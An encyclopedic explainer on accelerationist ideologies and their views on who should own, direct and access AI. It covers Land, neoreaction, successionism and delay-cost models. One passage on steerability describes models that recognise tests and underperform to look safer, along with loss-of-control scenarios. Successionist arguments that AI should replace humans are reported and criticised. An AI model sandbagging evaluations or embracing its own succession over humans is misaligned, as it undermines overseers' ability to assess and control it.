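# Ideologies favouring rapid AI development and their views on who should control it

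## What does it mean to favour rapid AI development, and what does control mean here?

Accelerationism is a family of views on which societies should speed up technological and economic change, now mainly the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists come from the libertarian right, the socialist left, the cryptocurrency world, national-security circles and AI companies, and they disagree sharply about who should own, direct and benefit from advanced AI. Much of the disagreement concerns the concentration of power, meaning that ownership, decision-making or the means of coercion end up with a few firms, states or individuals. Some accelerationists consider this the main danger of AI, while others hardly discuss it.

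Favouring rapid AI development can mean opposing a law, paying for data centres or publishing a model. It can also mean arguing against a pause, which would stop some AI development for a time, or against pacing, which would deliberately limit its rate. Many people who do these things would not call themselves accelerationists, and the label can mislead even when it fits. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the debate over AI risk into people who fear a catastrophe, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. It describes accelerationists as opponents of regulation and uses a single text to represent them, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That description fits Andreessen but not a socialist who wants fast automation under public ownership, so knowing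 that someone is an accelerationist tells us little about their views on control.

### Some basic terms

An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so which models count as frontier keeps changing. Training and running them takes compute, meaning computing hardware and processing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, also counts the necessary software and data centres as compute.

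Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. People can then run the model on their own machines and modify it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to its servers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that performs at least as well as humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would go well beyond that level. People disagree about how close existing systems are to AGI and how to tell.

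Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions count depends on the context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole. A model could therefore be well aligned with the company that built it but badly with everybody else.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of damage so severe that humanity could never recover its prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of such a risk from AI, argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would disempower and kill humans, and it calls for an international halt or strict regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that worries of this kind shape what effective altruists fund and which policies they support. Effective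 altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and effort do the most good. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which began online in 2022, takes its name partly in mockery of effective altruism.

### Where the word "accelerationism" comes from

The American writer Roger Zelazny used the word in his 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*. *Every Which Way but Loose* (Willems, 2014) recounts how an elite of planetary colonists poses as Hindu gods and oppresses its own descendants, until rebels called accelerationists overthrow it. The rebels want to give everyone the elite's knowledge and powers, so that there will be no more gods. Zelazny describes their creed as "a simple doctrine of sharing". The first accelerationists were therefore fictional characters fighting over who may use a powerful technology.

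The philosophical line starts with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked which path was the revolutionary one. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to do the opposite, to go further into the movement of the market and, in a phrase they took from Friedrich Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". They reasoned that capitalism loosens inherited customs, roles and hierarchies, and perhaps had not yet loosened them enough. Later readers, among them the British philosopher Nick Land in the 1990s, built far more definite doctrines on this tentative passage.

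Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, gave this tendency its name in 2010 and meant it as a criticism. He applied it to Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and the Jean Baudrillard of the mid-1970s. Karl Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. In a definition quoted in an e-flux essay, Noys says these writers answered that one must crash through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. He called this an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the strategy of making matters worse in the hope of something better. Noys had read Zelazny's novel, and Willems quotes him as saying that he echoed it unconsciously.

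Some heirs of the thinkers he criticised liked the word. In 2013, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, which, according to the *Radical Philosophy* essay *A Marxist heresy?*, urged the left to recover an accelerationist tendency it had suppressed. According to *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025), few people still embraced technology as a way to reach a future beyond capitalism, and the word had reappeared in the corporate world with e/acc, whose supporters want deregulated AI. The term has therefore been used both for people who hoped to break capitalism and for people who want more of it, though both groups favour speed. Far-right "militant accelerationism", which seeks to bring down society through violence and found white ethnostates, is something different.

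### Four senses of control

"Control" is the more ambiguous term. Engineers use it to mean the ability to influence how a system behaves, which includes stopping it. In politics it usually means power over a firm or a technology, which can cover ownership, decisions and access. Debates about AI switch between the two meanings, so it helps to distinguish these three kinds of political control from each other and from steerability, the engineering sense.

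Ownership concerns who holds the firms and the compute. Owners receive the profits and can sell or borrow against what they hold. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has a data-centre programme, Stargate, with pledges of $500 billion over four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The two figures measure different things, and pledged money may not be spent, but sums of this size suggest that few organisations can pay to develop frontier AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, put AI investment in 2026 on course to exceed the gross domestic product of a top-30 national economy.

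The decisions in question concern what developers build and when they release it. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices make biological weapons, but they released the models anyway with additional safeguards. The companies made that choice, though it affected many people who owned no shares in them. The people who own a firm may not be the ones who make its decisions. Shareholders may own a firm whose managers decide on every release, and a government that owns no part of a firm may still forbid a release. There are also weaker forms of influence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports give the office information but not a say in releases.

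Access concerns who may use the systems. Open-weight models are the clearest example of wide access, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs a closed model can refuse a customer or shut an account. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It credits them with particular benefits for research and customisation, but also links them to many incidents of misuse, since users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Publishing weights widens access, but the publisher keeps its data centres and alone decides whether its next model will be open too.

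Steerability concerns whether humans can direct AI systems at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This has not happened, but some of the difficulties that would lead to it have begun to appear in safety testing. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may show less than its full ability to cause harm when tested, which makes it look safer than it is. Developers also now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this arrangement.

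One kind of control over AI can change without the others changing. If a government bought a majority stake in a leading AI company but kept the same managers, safety tests and customers, only the ownership would change. If the company instead published its model's weights, more people would immediately gain access and the company could no longer withdraw the model, but its shareholders would stay the same. An accelerationist who promises to "spread control" or "democratise AI" may mean either change.

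People also disagree about which kind of control matters most, and their answers depend largely on whether they expect AI to remain steerable. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise MIRI's position as being that the governments, militaries or laboratories in charge of a superintelligence would gain immense power for a short while, after which the systems themselves would hold it. Those who expect AI to remain an obedient tool worry instead that it would make its few owners very powerful. Successionists think it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, so they do not see the end of human steering as a disaster in itself.

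### Support with and without conditions

Unconditional support for speed is the view that faster AI development is good, or that nobody should resist it, whoever owns and controls the result. Conditional support is the view that faster development is good only if a stated political or institutional condition holds. The test is what a supporter would want if the condition failed. For example, someone who favours rapid automation under public ownership supports speed conditionally if they would prefer slow automation to fast automation in private hands. If they would still choose fast automation, their support is unconditional and public ownership is only a preference.

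The test does not classify everyone clearly. Supporters of e/acc do not mind which company wins, and in that respect their support is unconditional. But they want competition and no central restraint, and it is unclear how many of them would support a state monopoly that developed AI faster. Classification is also difficult when someone wants acceleration now and expects to secure their condition later. Unless and until that condition is met, their support has the same practical effect as unconditional support.

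Unconditional accelerationism (u/acc) is the name of a small current of the late 2010s, not a general term for supporting acceleration without conditions. The current draws on Land and developed mostly on blogs, and its distinctive claim is that no political programme can steer acceleration. One of its early texts, *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), argues that planners need an overview of whatever they plan, and that societies are becoming too complex for anyone to have one, including decentralised planners. This is a claim about what collective action can achieve, and the 2020 blog post *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* objects at length to readers who take the current's "anti-praxis" to mean doing nothing. Andreessen sets no condition on which entrepreneurs should come out ahead, but he differs from u/acc because he credits entrepreneurs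 with progress, which shows far more faith in human direction than u/acc allows.

### The positions side by side

The table lists six positions by preferred controller. The first belongs to u/acc, and the second to both e/acc and techno-optimism, the outlook of Andreessen and his allies. Left accelerationism, which Williams and Srnicek began, favours public ownership. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The remaining two are more arguments than movements. Politicians and strategists argue for control by their own country, most often the United States, and AI companies argue for control by themselves. People combine these positions, and a company executive may well argue for both company control and national leadership in the same speech.

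| Position | Reason for speed | Condition | Preferred controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human controller (u/acc) | Acceleration is already under way, and collective politics cannot steer it | None | None |
| Markets (e/acc, techno-optimism) | Technology and growth solve human problems, and delay has a cost | None as to who wins, but no central restraint | Competing firms, their investors and their customers |
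| Public ownership (left accelerationism) | Automation can free people from work | Automation leaves private control | The public, through collective institutions |
| Distributed defence (d/acc) | Better defences protect people without a central authority | Technologies that favour defence and spread power come first | Many separate individuals, communities and countries |
| National leadership | A rival state would otherwise gain the advantage | The home country and its allies stay ahead | A national government together with domestic firms |
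| Careful companies | Others will build powerful AI anyway, perhaps with less care | The leading developers take safety seriously | Safety-minded companies, under some outside oversight |

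## Why do supporters think that faster is better?

Most accelerationists, whoever they want in control, argue that advanced AI could cure diseases and end poverty, so people will die or suffer needlessly until it arrives. Andreessen put this argument most harshly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had its development not been blocked, are "a form of murder". 404 Media quoted and criticised this passage in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*.

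Andreessen's word "murder" normally means killing someone on purpose. A legislator who delays an AI model does not intend anyone's death, and most people would blame the disease when a patient dies. The word also implies that patients are owed the fastest possible development, so that anyone who slows it takes something from them. By the same standard, a developer whose haste caused a catastrophe would be a murderer too. Even without the word, there is a serious claim that delay can lead to deaths and that people who propose it should take those deaths into account.

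Some people who want to slow AI development accept that doing so could delay cures. One writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who thinks that developers should ideally move a lot slower, notes that about 150,000 people die every day. The writer expects that AI systems able to do human research work could bring forward by many decades cures that people now expect in 2200.

### What a year's delay costs

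In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a slightly higher figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Suppose that AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. Then 0.76% of people would die during a year's delay, while extinction would kill everyone. For people now alive, the delay is worth it only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.24%. With 150,000 deaths a day, the threshold is 0.67 points.

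No technology would end all deaths on the day it arrived, and some people might never get it. The table shows how the threshold falls under weaker assumptions. Where only a fifth of people have access, their death rate is assumed to be the same as everyone else's.

| What AI would prevent | Deaths from a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
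| All deaths among the fifth of people with access | 12.4 million | 0.15 percentage points |
| A tenth of all deaths | 6.2 million | 0.076 percentage points |
| A tenth of deaths among the fifth with access | 1.2 million | 0.015 percentage points |

Limited access also gives people different interests. Someone who will never receive the treatments still faces the full risk of extinction, so for that person any reduction in the risk is worth a year's delay.

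A year's delay could lead to just as many deaths even if AI's benefits arrived gradually. Suppose AI prevented a twentieth of deaths in its first year, two twentieths in its second, and so on until it prevented them all. Launching it a year later would mean an extra twentieth of a year's deaths in each of 20 years, which adds up to the same 62 million. But half of those deaths would come more than ten years after the original launch date, by which time ordinary medicine might have saved some of the same people.

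The table counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 20. If AI cured diseases but did nothing about ageing, the people it saved might gain ten years each on average, whereas the average person would lose about 40 to extinction. The threshold would then drop from 0.76 points to 0.19. If AI reversed ageing, the old would have as much to gain as the young, and the threshold would stay at 0.76.

Nobody can measure how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, a year's delay cuts it by two percentage points, which is more than every threshold in the table. If the risk is 5%, the same research cuts it by only half a point, which is less than the highest threshold. People who agree about the value of life can therefore still disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk, or the effect of delay on it, differently.

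### Whose lives count

These sums leave out everyone who has not been born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who could ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion humans. On these figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling those stars.

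Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

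In the same paper, Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, but not the loss of people who might have existed. If current people have only about 40 years left whatever happens, he saw no easy answer on speed or safety. But if technology could keep them alive for far longer, they need it to arrive before they die, which is a reason for speed.

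In 2026 he worked out this case for existing people. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once, with probability x. Launching immediately then gives people more expected years than never launching if

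(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the promised life extension. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, with no change in its quality, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice that most supporters of a pause have in mind. For them, the more relevant part of the paper is a formula for the best length of delay:

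t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if launch happens today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's mortality figures, the best choice is to launch at once if the starting risk is 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait a little over nine years if it is 50%. If safety work removes only 1% a year, launching at once is best even at a starting risk of 50%, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

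One simplification makes these delays too short. Bostrom sets the death rate, m₀, at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live, but only about 0.76% of people die each year because most of the world is fairly young. Using 0.76% instead lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it suggests that the case against waiting several years is weaker than the eight-month result implies.

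Bostrom also varies other assumptions. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and this kind of caution lengthens the best delay. Assuming that life after launch would be much better generally shortens it. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable would. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours speed.

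He suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have it to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could concentrate power. An exemption for national security might move the work into the military, with less democratic oversight, and an apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause might become authoritarian.

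The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. Almost any gain in safety justifies waiting if the possible inhabitants of the distant future count fully, but the losses from waiting grow quickly if only existing people count and AI could greatly extend their lives. Bostrom did not claim to have settled which view is right. In a note at the top of the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had meant to include the impersonal analysis, which would focus on minimising existential risk, but had left it out for length. Anyone who cites the 97% figure as a general case for speed therefore leaves out possible future people, a consideration Bostrom once thought decisive.

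Older people do not always want what the calculation implies, either. Olle Häggström, who is 58, criticised Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead* and called AI accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Bostrom measures the benefits mostly in years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in order to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a society runs a powerful AI for as long as it chooses. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending the world. The society should stop at the level of consumption c* where

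v(c*) = g/δ.

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in income, until further growth no longer justifies the risk.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones assumes that AI brings growth of 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, so the society should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the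 accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should not start at all, because g/δ is then 5 and v is already 6. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so these results are not forecasts.

In a second model, the society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if growth rises from 2% to 10% a year.

| Curvature (γ) | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the yearly death rate |
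|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1% when γ is 2, because the benefit people get from consumption has a ceiling. Longer life does not lose its value in this way, and people can weigh it directly against the risk of death. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine. An AI that made people much richer without helping them live longer would justify a risk of only a few per cent, unless γ is close to 1.

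Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can raise the acceptable risk to around 90%, if AI lets all of them live longer. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because the society in his model must either adopt AI or do without it forever. A society that waits for a safer version can still give later generations longer lives. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research is lowering the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, reported that some pauses are optimal.

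### If the course is fixed, why hurry?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, an American startup, to build simulated workplaces and training data for AI that could automate the entire economy. When they announced it in April 2025, many people online attacked the plan, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

The founders say that nobody can prevent full automation. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physics and economics largely determine the order in which societies discover technologies. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Spanish and the Aztecs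 both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies.

The founders also answer some counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but many still sought nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so the fact that countries have held back for a generation proves little. AI that replaces workers, they argue, would bring large gains quickly, and a country that refused it would fall behind. They conclude that their only real choice is whether to hasten automation or let others do it.

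Their examples show that several people often reach an invention at about the same time, once the necessary earlier discoveries exist. This does not rule out governments moving the date by five or ten years, which would be enough to matter in Bostrom's calculation. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible. The arrival of a technology also does not determine who holds it, as only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

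The claim that full automation is inevitable also cannot justify a duty to hurry. If nobody can change when it arrives, hurrying achieves nothing. If people can change the date, they need a reason to prefer an earlier one, and they can also use that freedom to make the technology safer. At most, inevitability would excuse taking part, since others would do the work anyway, but by the same reasoning Mechanize can claim little credit for the benefits.

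The founders also want automation soon because they think it could produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. This is the delay-cost argument again, and it depends on the level of risk. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they complain that the best-known book predicting extinction from AI offers little evidence. Even if they are right, weak evidence for a very high risk does not show that the risk is very low. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the founders' beliefs are wrong, but that founding the company made sense given those beliefs. They include that AGI is fairly far off and that acceleration does not make the problems harder.

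### Who would receive the benefits

The delay-cost argument counts the value of cures and wealth arriving, but largely takes their distribution for granted. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens and the people who launch AGI might gain disproportionately, but treats such questions as outside his paper's scope. Jones uses consumption per person, an average that can rise even if most people become poorer.

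Full automation makes this omission serious, because most people live mainly on their wages. Mechanize's *Life after work* says that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, but predicts that most people will be much better off, living on investments, rent and government payments. People without property would then depend on the state or on the owners of the machines. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* says that the future will probably be extremely unequal if labour's share of income collapses, though demand for things only humans can provide, such as live performance, might keep some wages up.

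Governments and owners might not choose to share the gains from automation. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes the view that ordinary people won many of their rights because they could strike or revolt, so those rights are at risk once the powerful no longer need workers. If this is right, workers have to secure their share while employers still depend on them, and faster automation gives them less time to do it.

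## Why do some accelerationists think no one can or should control AI?

Some accelerationists think no one controls AI, and others think humans shouldn't. Nick Land argues that capitalism and AI form a single process that works through people but is not under their control, and unconditional accelerationists (u/acc) adopted much of his account. Successionists instead make a moral claim about who should succeed humans. Neither view implies the other. Even if nobody can control AI, the result may still be terrible, and someone who would welcome AI rule may think humans could easily prevent it.

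### Land's runaway process

Land, born in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. He presented *Meltdown*, one of his best-known texts, at a Warwick conference in spring 1994. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed philosophy with science fiction, digital culture and the occult.

*Meltdown* reads more like science fiction than an argument. In its opening lines, Renaissance calculation and ocean navigation set off an economic take-off, technology and commerce speed each other up until social order crumbles, and markets begin to produce intelligence. Land writes that politics "tries to get a grip". He calls this process a technocapital singularity. Technocapital is his term for technology and capitalism as a single self-reinforcing process, and a singularity is a point after which machines change the world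 too fast for people to follow. Land later describes world commerce wrecking the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's trade system, two German Reichs and the Soviet International. These are poor examples of commerce defeating politics, because rival states and their armies caused much of the destruction.

Land explained the mechanism more soberly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. With positive feedback, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Land thinks commerce and industry drive each other this way. For example, sales pay for machines that make goods cheaper, and lower prices attract more buyers, whose money pays for more machines. He sees no purpose in the process except its own growth, and describes mankind as "its temporary host, not its master".

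Governments can slow this process, but Land doubts that they can keep doing so. Deliberation takes time, and acceleration leaves less and less of it. He argues that by the time the public starts to debate the problem, any response would take too long.

Land regards AI and capitalism as part of the same process. According to Crónica's *El capitalismo... ¿cobró conciencia y usa la IA* (2026), he means that capitalism organises itself, learns and expands through markets, finance and technology, not necessarily that it is conscious. The Mexican newspaper traces this idea to Karl Marx, who expected production to depend more and more on society's shared scientific knowledge, which he called the general intellect. Marx thought that this would weaken capitalism, because its profits come from wage labour. Land instead treats the general intellect as the intelligence of capital itself.

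Markets process information that no single participant has, but they could do so without having any aims, and positive feedback does not by itself put a process beyond control. Suppose that firms get back $110 for every $100 they invest and reinvest all of it, so that investment grows by 10% each round. A tax that took a tenth of the $110 would leave $99, and investment would slowly shrink. Land therefore needs a further claim, that governments will not impose such a restraint or cannot maintain it, perhaps because investors would move to a country without one. His argument depends on rivalry between states at least as much as on cybernetics, and states have sometimes agreed to limit their rivalry.

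Land does not expect humanity to survive. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in 1994, a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. The philosopher Vincent Lê's essay for the magazine Aeon, *The no-human future* (2026), centres on this prediction. Lê thinks Land's one aim throughout his career has been to attack the human habit of treating ourselves as the centre of reality. Around 1988 Land hoped a revolt against capitalism would break the habit. By 1993 he had come to think capitalist technology would do it better, because a superintelligence would expose the limits of human minds.

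This reading explains how Land could move from the far left to the far right without changing his main concern. It also distinguishes him from effective accelerationists (e/acc), who borrowed his language but mostly promise that the machines will serve people. For Land the end of humanity is a joyous prospect, and all humans can contribute is to "simply get out of the way", according to a later part of the essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026). Lê makes this attitude easier to understand but gives little reason to share it, since people can accept that their values will not last forever and still prefer a world that contains those values.

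### States run like companies

In 2012 Land published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a series of online essays whose title became another name for neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that had developed on blogs. Much of the series summarises the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk* describes the tone as ambiguous but presents Land as broadly agreeing with Yarvin.

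Land's essays compare elected politicians to caretakers who will soon lose their posts. They cannot sell the state or keep it, so they gain by spending whatever they can on their supporters before their opponents take over. Land borrows this argument from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who thinks that a hereditary king exploits his country less recklessly because he owns it. Land thinks voters make this worse by demanding benefits now at the expense of long-term investment. "Democracy consumes progress", he writes. La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* connects this to his earlier theory that democracy slows capitalism down, because redistribution protects people and institutions that creative destruction would otherwise displace.

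Yarvin's remedy, neocameralism, treats a state as "a business which owns a country". The founders of such a state would first work out who really holds political power, including officials, judges, academics and journalists, and what their favours are worth, then convert that power into tradable shares. The shareholders would elect a board, which would appoint a chief executive. The state would try to maximise its long-term value. Residents would be customers with no vote, though they could leave. Yarvin's closest historical examples are Frederick the Great's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai.

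The evidence for this programme is weak. Land notes that industrialisation came before mass democracy and infers that democracy contributes nothing to material progress, but the order of events shows only that democracy did not start the growth. Yarvin picks successful undemocratic states as his examples and leaves out the many that are poor and badly run. The essays also liken the moral condemnation of racism to the doctrine of original sin and criticise what they describe as a taboo on questioning whether human groups are biologically alike.

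A company-run state has human owners, which seems to conflict with the idea of a process that nobody controls. Land could reply that competition would limit what shareholders could do with the state they owned. If businesses and residents can leave, a state that puts anything ahead of growth will lose them to its competitors. A June 2017 interview with Land, listed on the blog synthetic zerØ, is titled *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, which fits this reading, since many small states would compete with no authority above them.

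Competition for residents restrains a state's owners only while they need residents. A state that earned its money from AI and automated factories could lose most of its population and stay rich. Those who remained would have no vote, and the right to leave would be of little use to anyone whom no other country would admit. The owners would also make the political decisions and control the police, which is close to a complete concentration of power.

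Land's politics also conflicts with his claim that politics is too slow to matter. He has little reason to replace democracy unless political choices make a lasting difference to acceleration, and if democracy can hold acceleration back for decades, those choices do affect it. He could reply that politics can slow acceleration but never direct it, but supporters of a pause are only asking to slow it.

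### Unconditional accelerationism and antipraxis

By 2017 Land thought that left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism and that the younger writers of u/acc had taken over the subject. He dismissed the left's project because he defines capital as whatever drives acceleration, so no system that accelerates can be anti-capitalist. But by that definition he would also have to call publicly owned automation capital if it grew quickly, so his argument does not rule out public ownership.

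Edmund Berger and Vincent Garton supplied much of the theory of u/acc in blog posts that year. Berger argued that nobody has the overview planners need, and Garton's *Unconditional Accelerationism as Antipraxis* explains how to live with this conclusion. Praxis is action guided by theory, and on the left it usually means organised action to transform society. Garton thinks people who pursue such projects greatly overrate what humans can direct. In his view, those who give them up may do whatever they find good or interesting, as long as they realise the results will mostly serve ends other than their own.

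The argument counts against both left-wing and right-wing programmes. A left-wing programme needs a party, movement or state that understands the economy well enough to redirect it. A right-wing programme such as Yarvin's needs someone to value every political favour, hand out the shares and protect the new arrangement from its enemies. Both assume that some group can stand outside the process and guide it. U/acc keeps most of Land's account of acceleration but stops looking for such a group. *U/Acc Primer*, a guide to u/acc, jokes that its additions are not that different from accelerationism's core observations.

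Nobody has an overview of the world economy, but people have still changed parts of it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They needed a list of substances, a timetable and some substitutes, but no theory of society. Frontier AI has fewer obvious substitutes, and the gains from breaking an agreement could be much larger. However, it depends on a few very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Berger's argument is therefore stronger against plans to direct all technological change than against a rule on one of its inputs.

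### Handing the future to better minds

Successionists need not accept Land's theory of capitalism. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. They would work for us for a while, then go their own way while humanity faded like an ageing parent. Moravec also imagined how individuals might follow them by moving their minds onto computers. A robot surgeon would simulate a thin layer of a patient's brain, check that the simulation behaved like the original, and remove the tissue. It would repeat this layer by layer until the whole mind ran on the machine.

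Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) how Page argued about it with Elon Musk at a party. Page defended digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and he called Musk a speciesist for treating life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk has told the story too, but outsiders know Page's reasoning mainly from other people's accounts.

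The computer scientist Richard Sutton has made his case in public. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk on AI succession, he said that people should prepare for it but not fear it. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No single body decides on behalf of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
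3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the cleverest people seldom rule, because property, numbers, weapons and position also matter. With tight controls, an AI company might keep power over systems much more intelligent than its staff. Sutton also predicts that AI will succeed humans without showing that this would be good. He leaves that partly to us, since we can regard AI as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

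Such ideas seemed eccentric even in Silicon Valley around 2015. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says they are now very common in his circles, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025). One insider's impression does not show how many AI developers agree.

Daniel Faggella, an American who writes and interviews researchers about AI, would give up human rule only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and values instead of pursuing one fixed goal forever. Faggella opposes a race to build just any superintelligence and wants countries to coordinate. His support for speed therefore depends on the character of the AI, not on who owns it.

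### Can a trend justify itself?

Land and Sutton both expect AI to overtake humans regardless of what most people want. If they are right, people have reason to prepare. But being inevitable wouldn't make the outcome good, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make killing acceptable.

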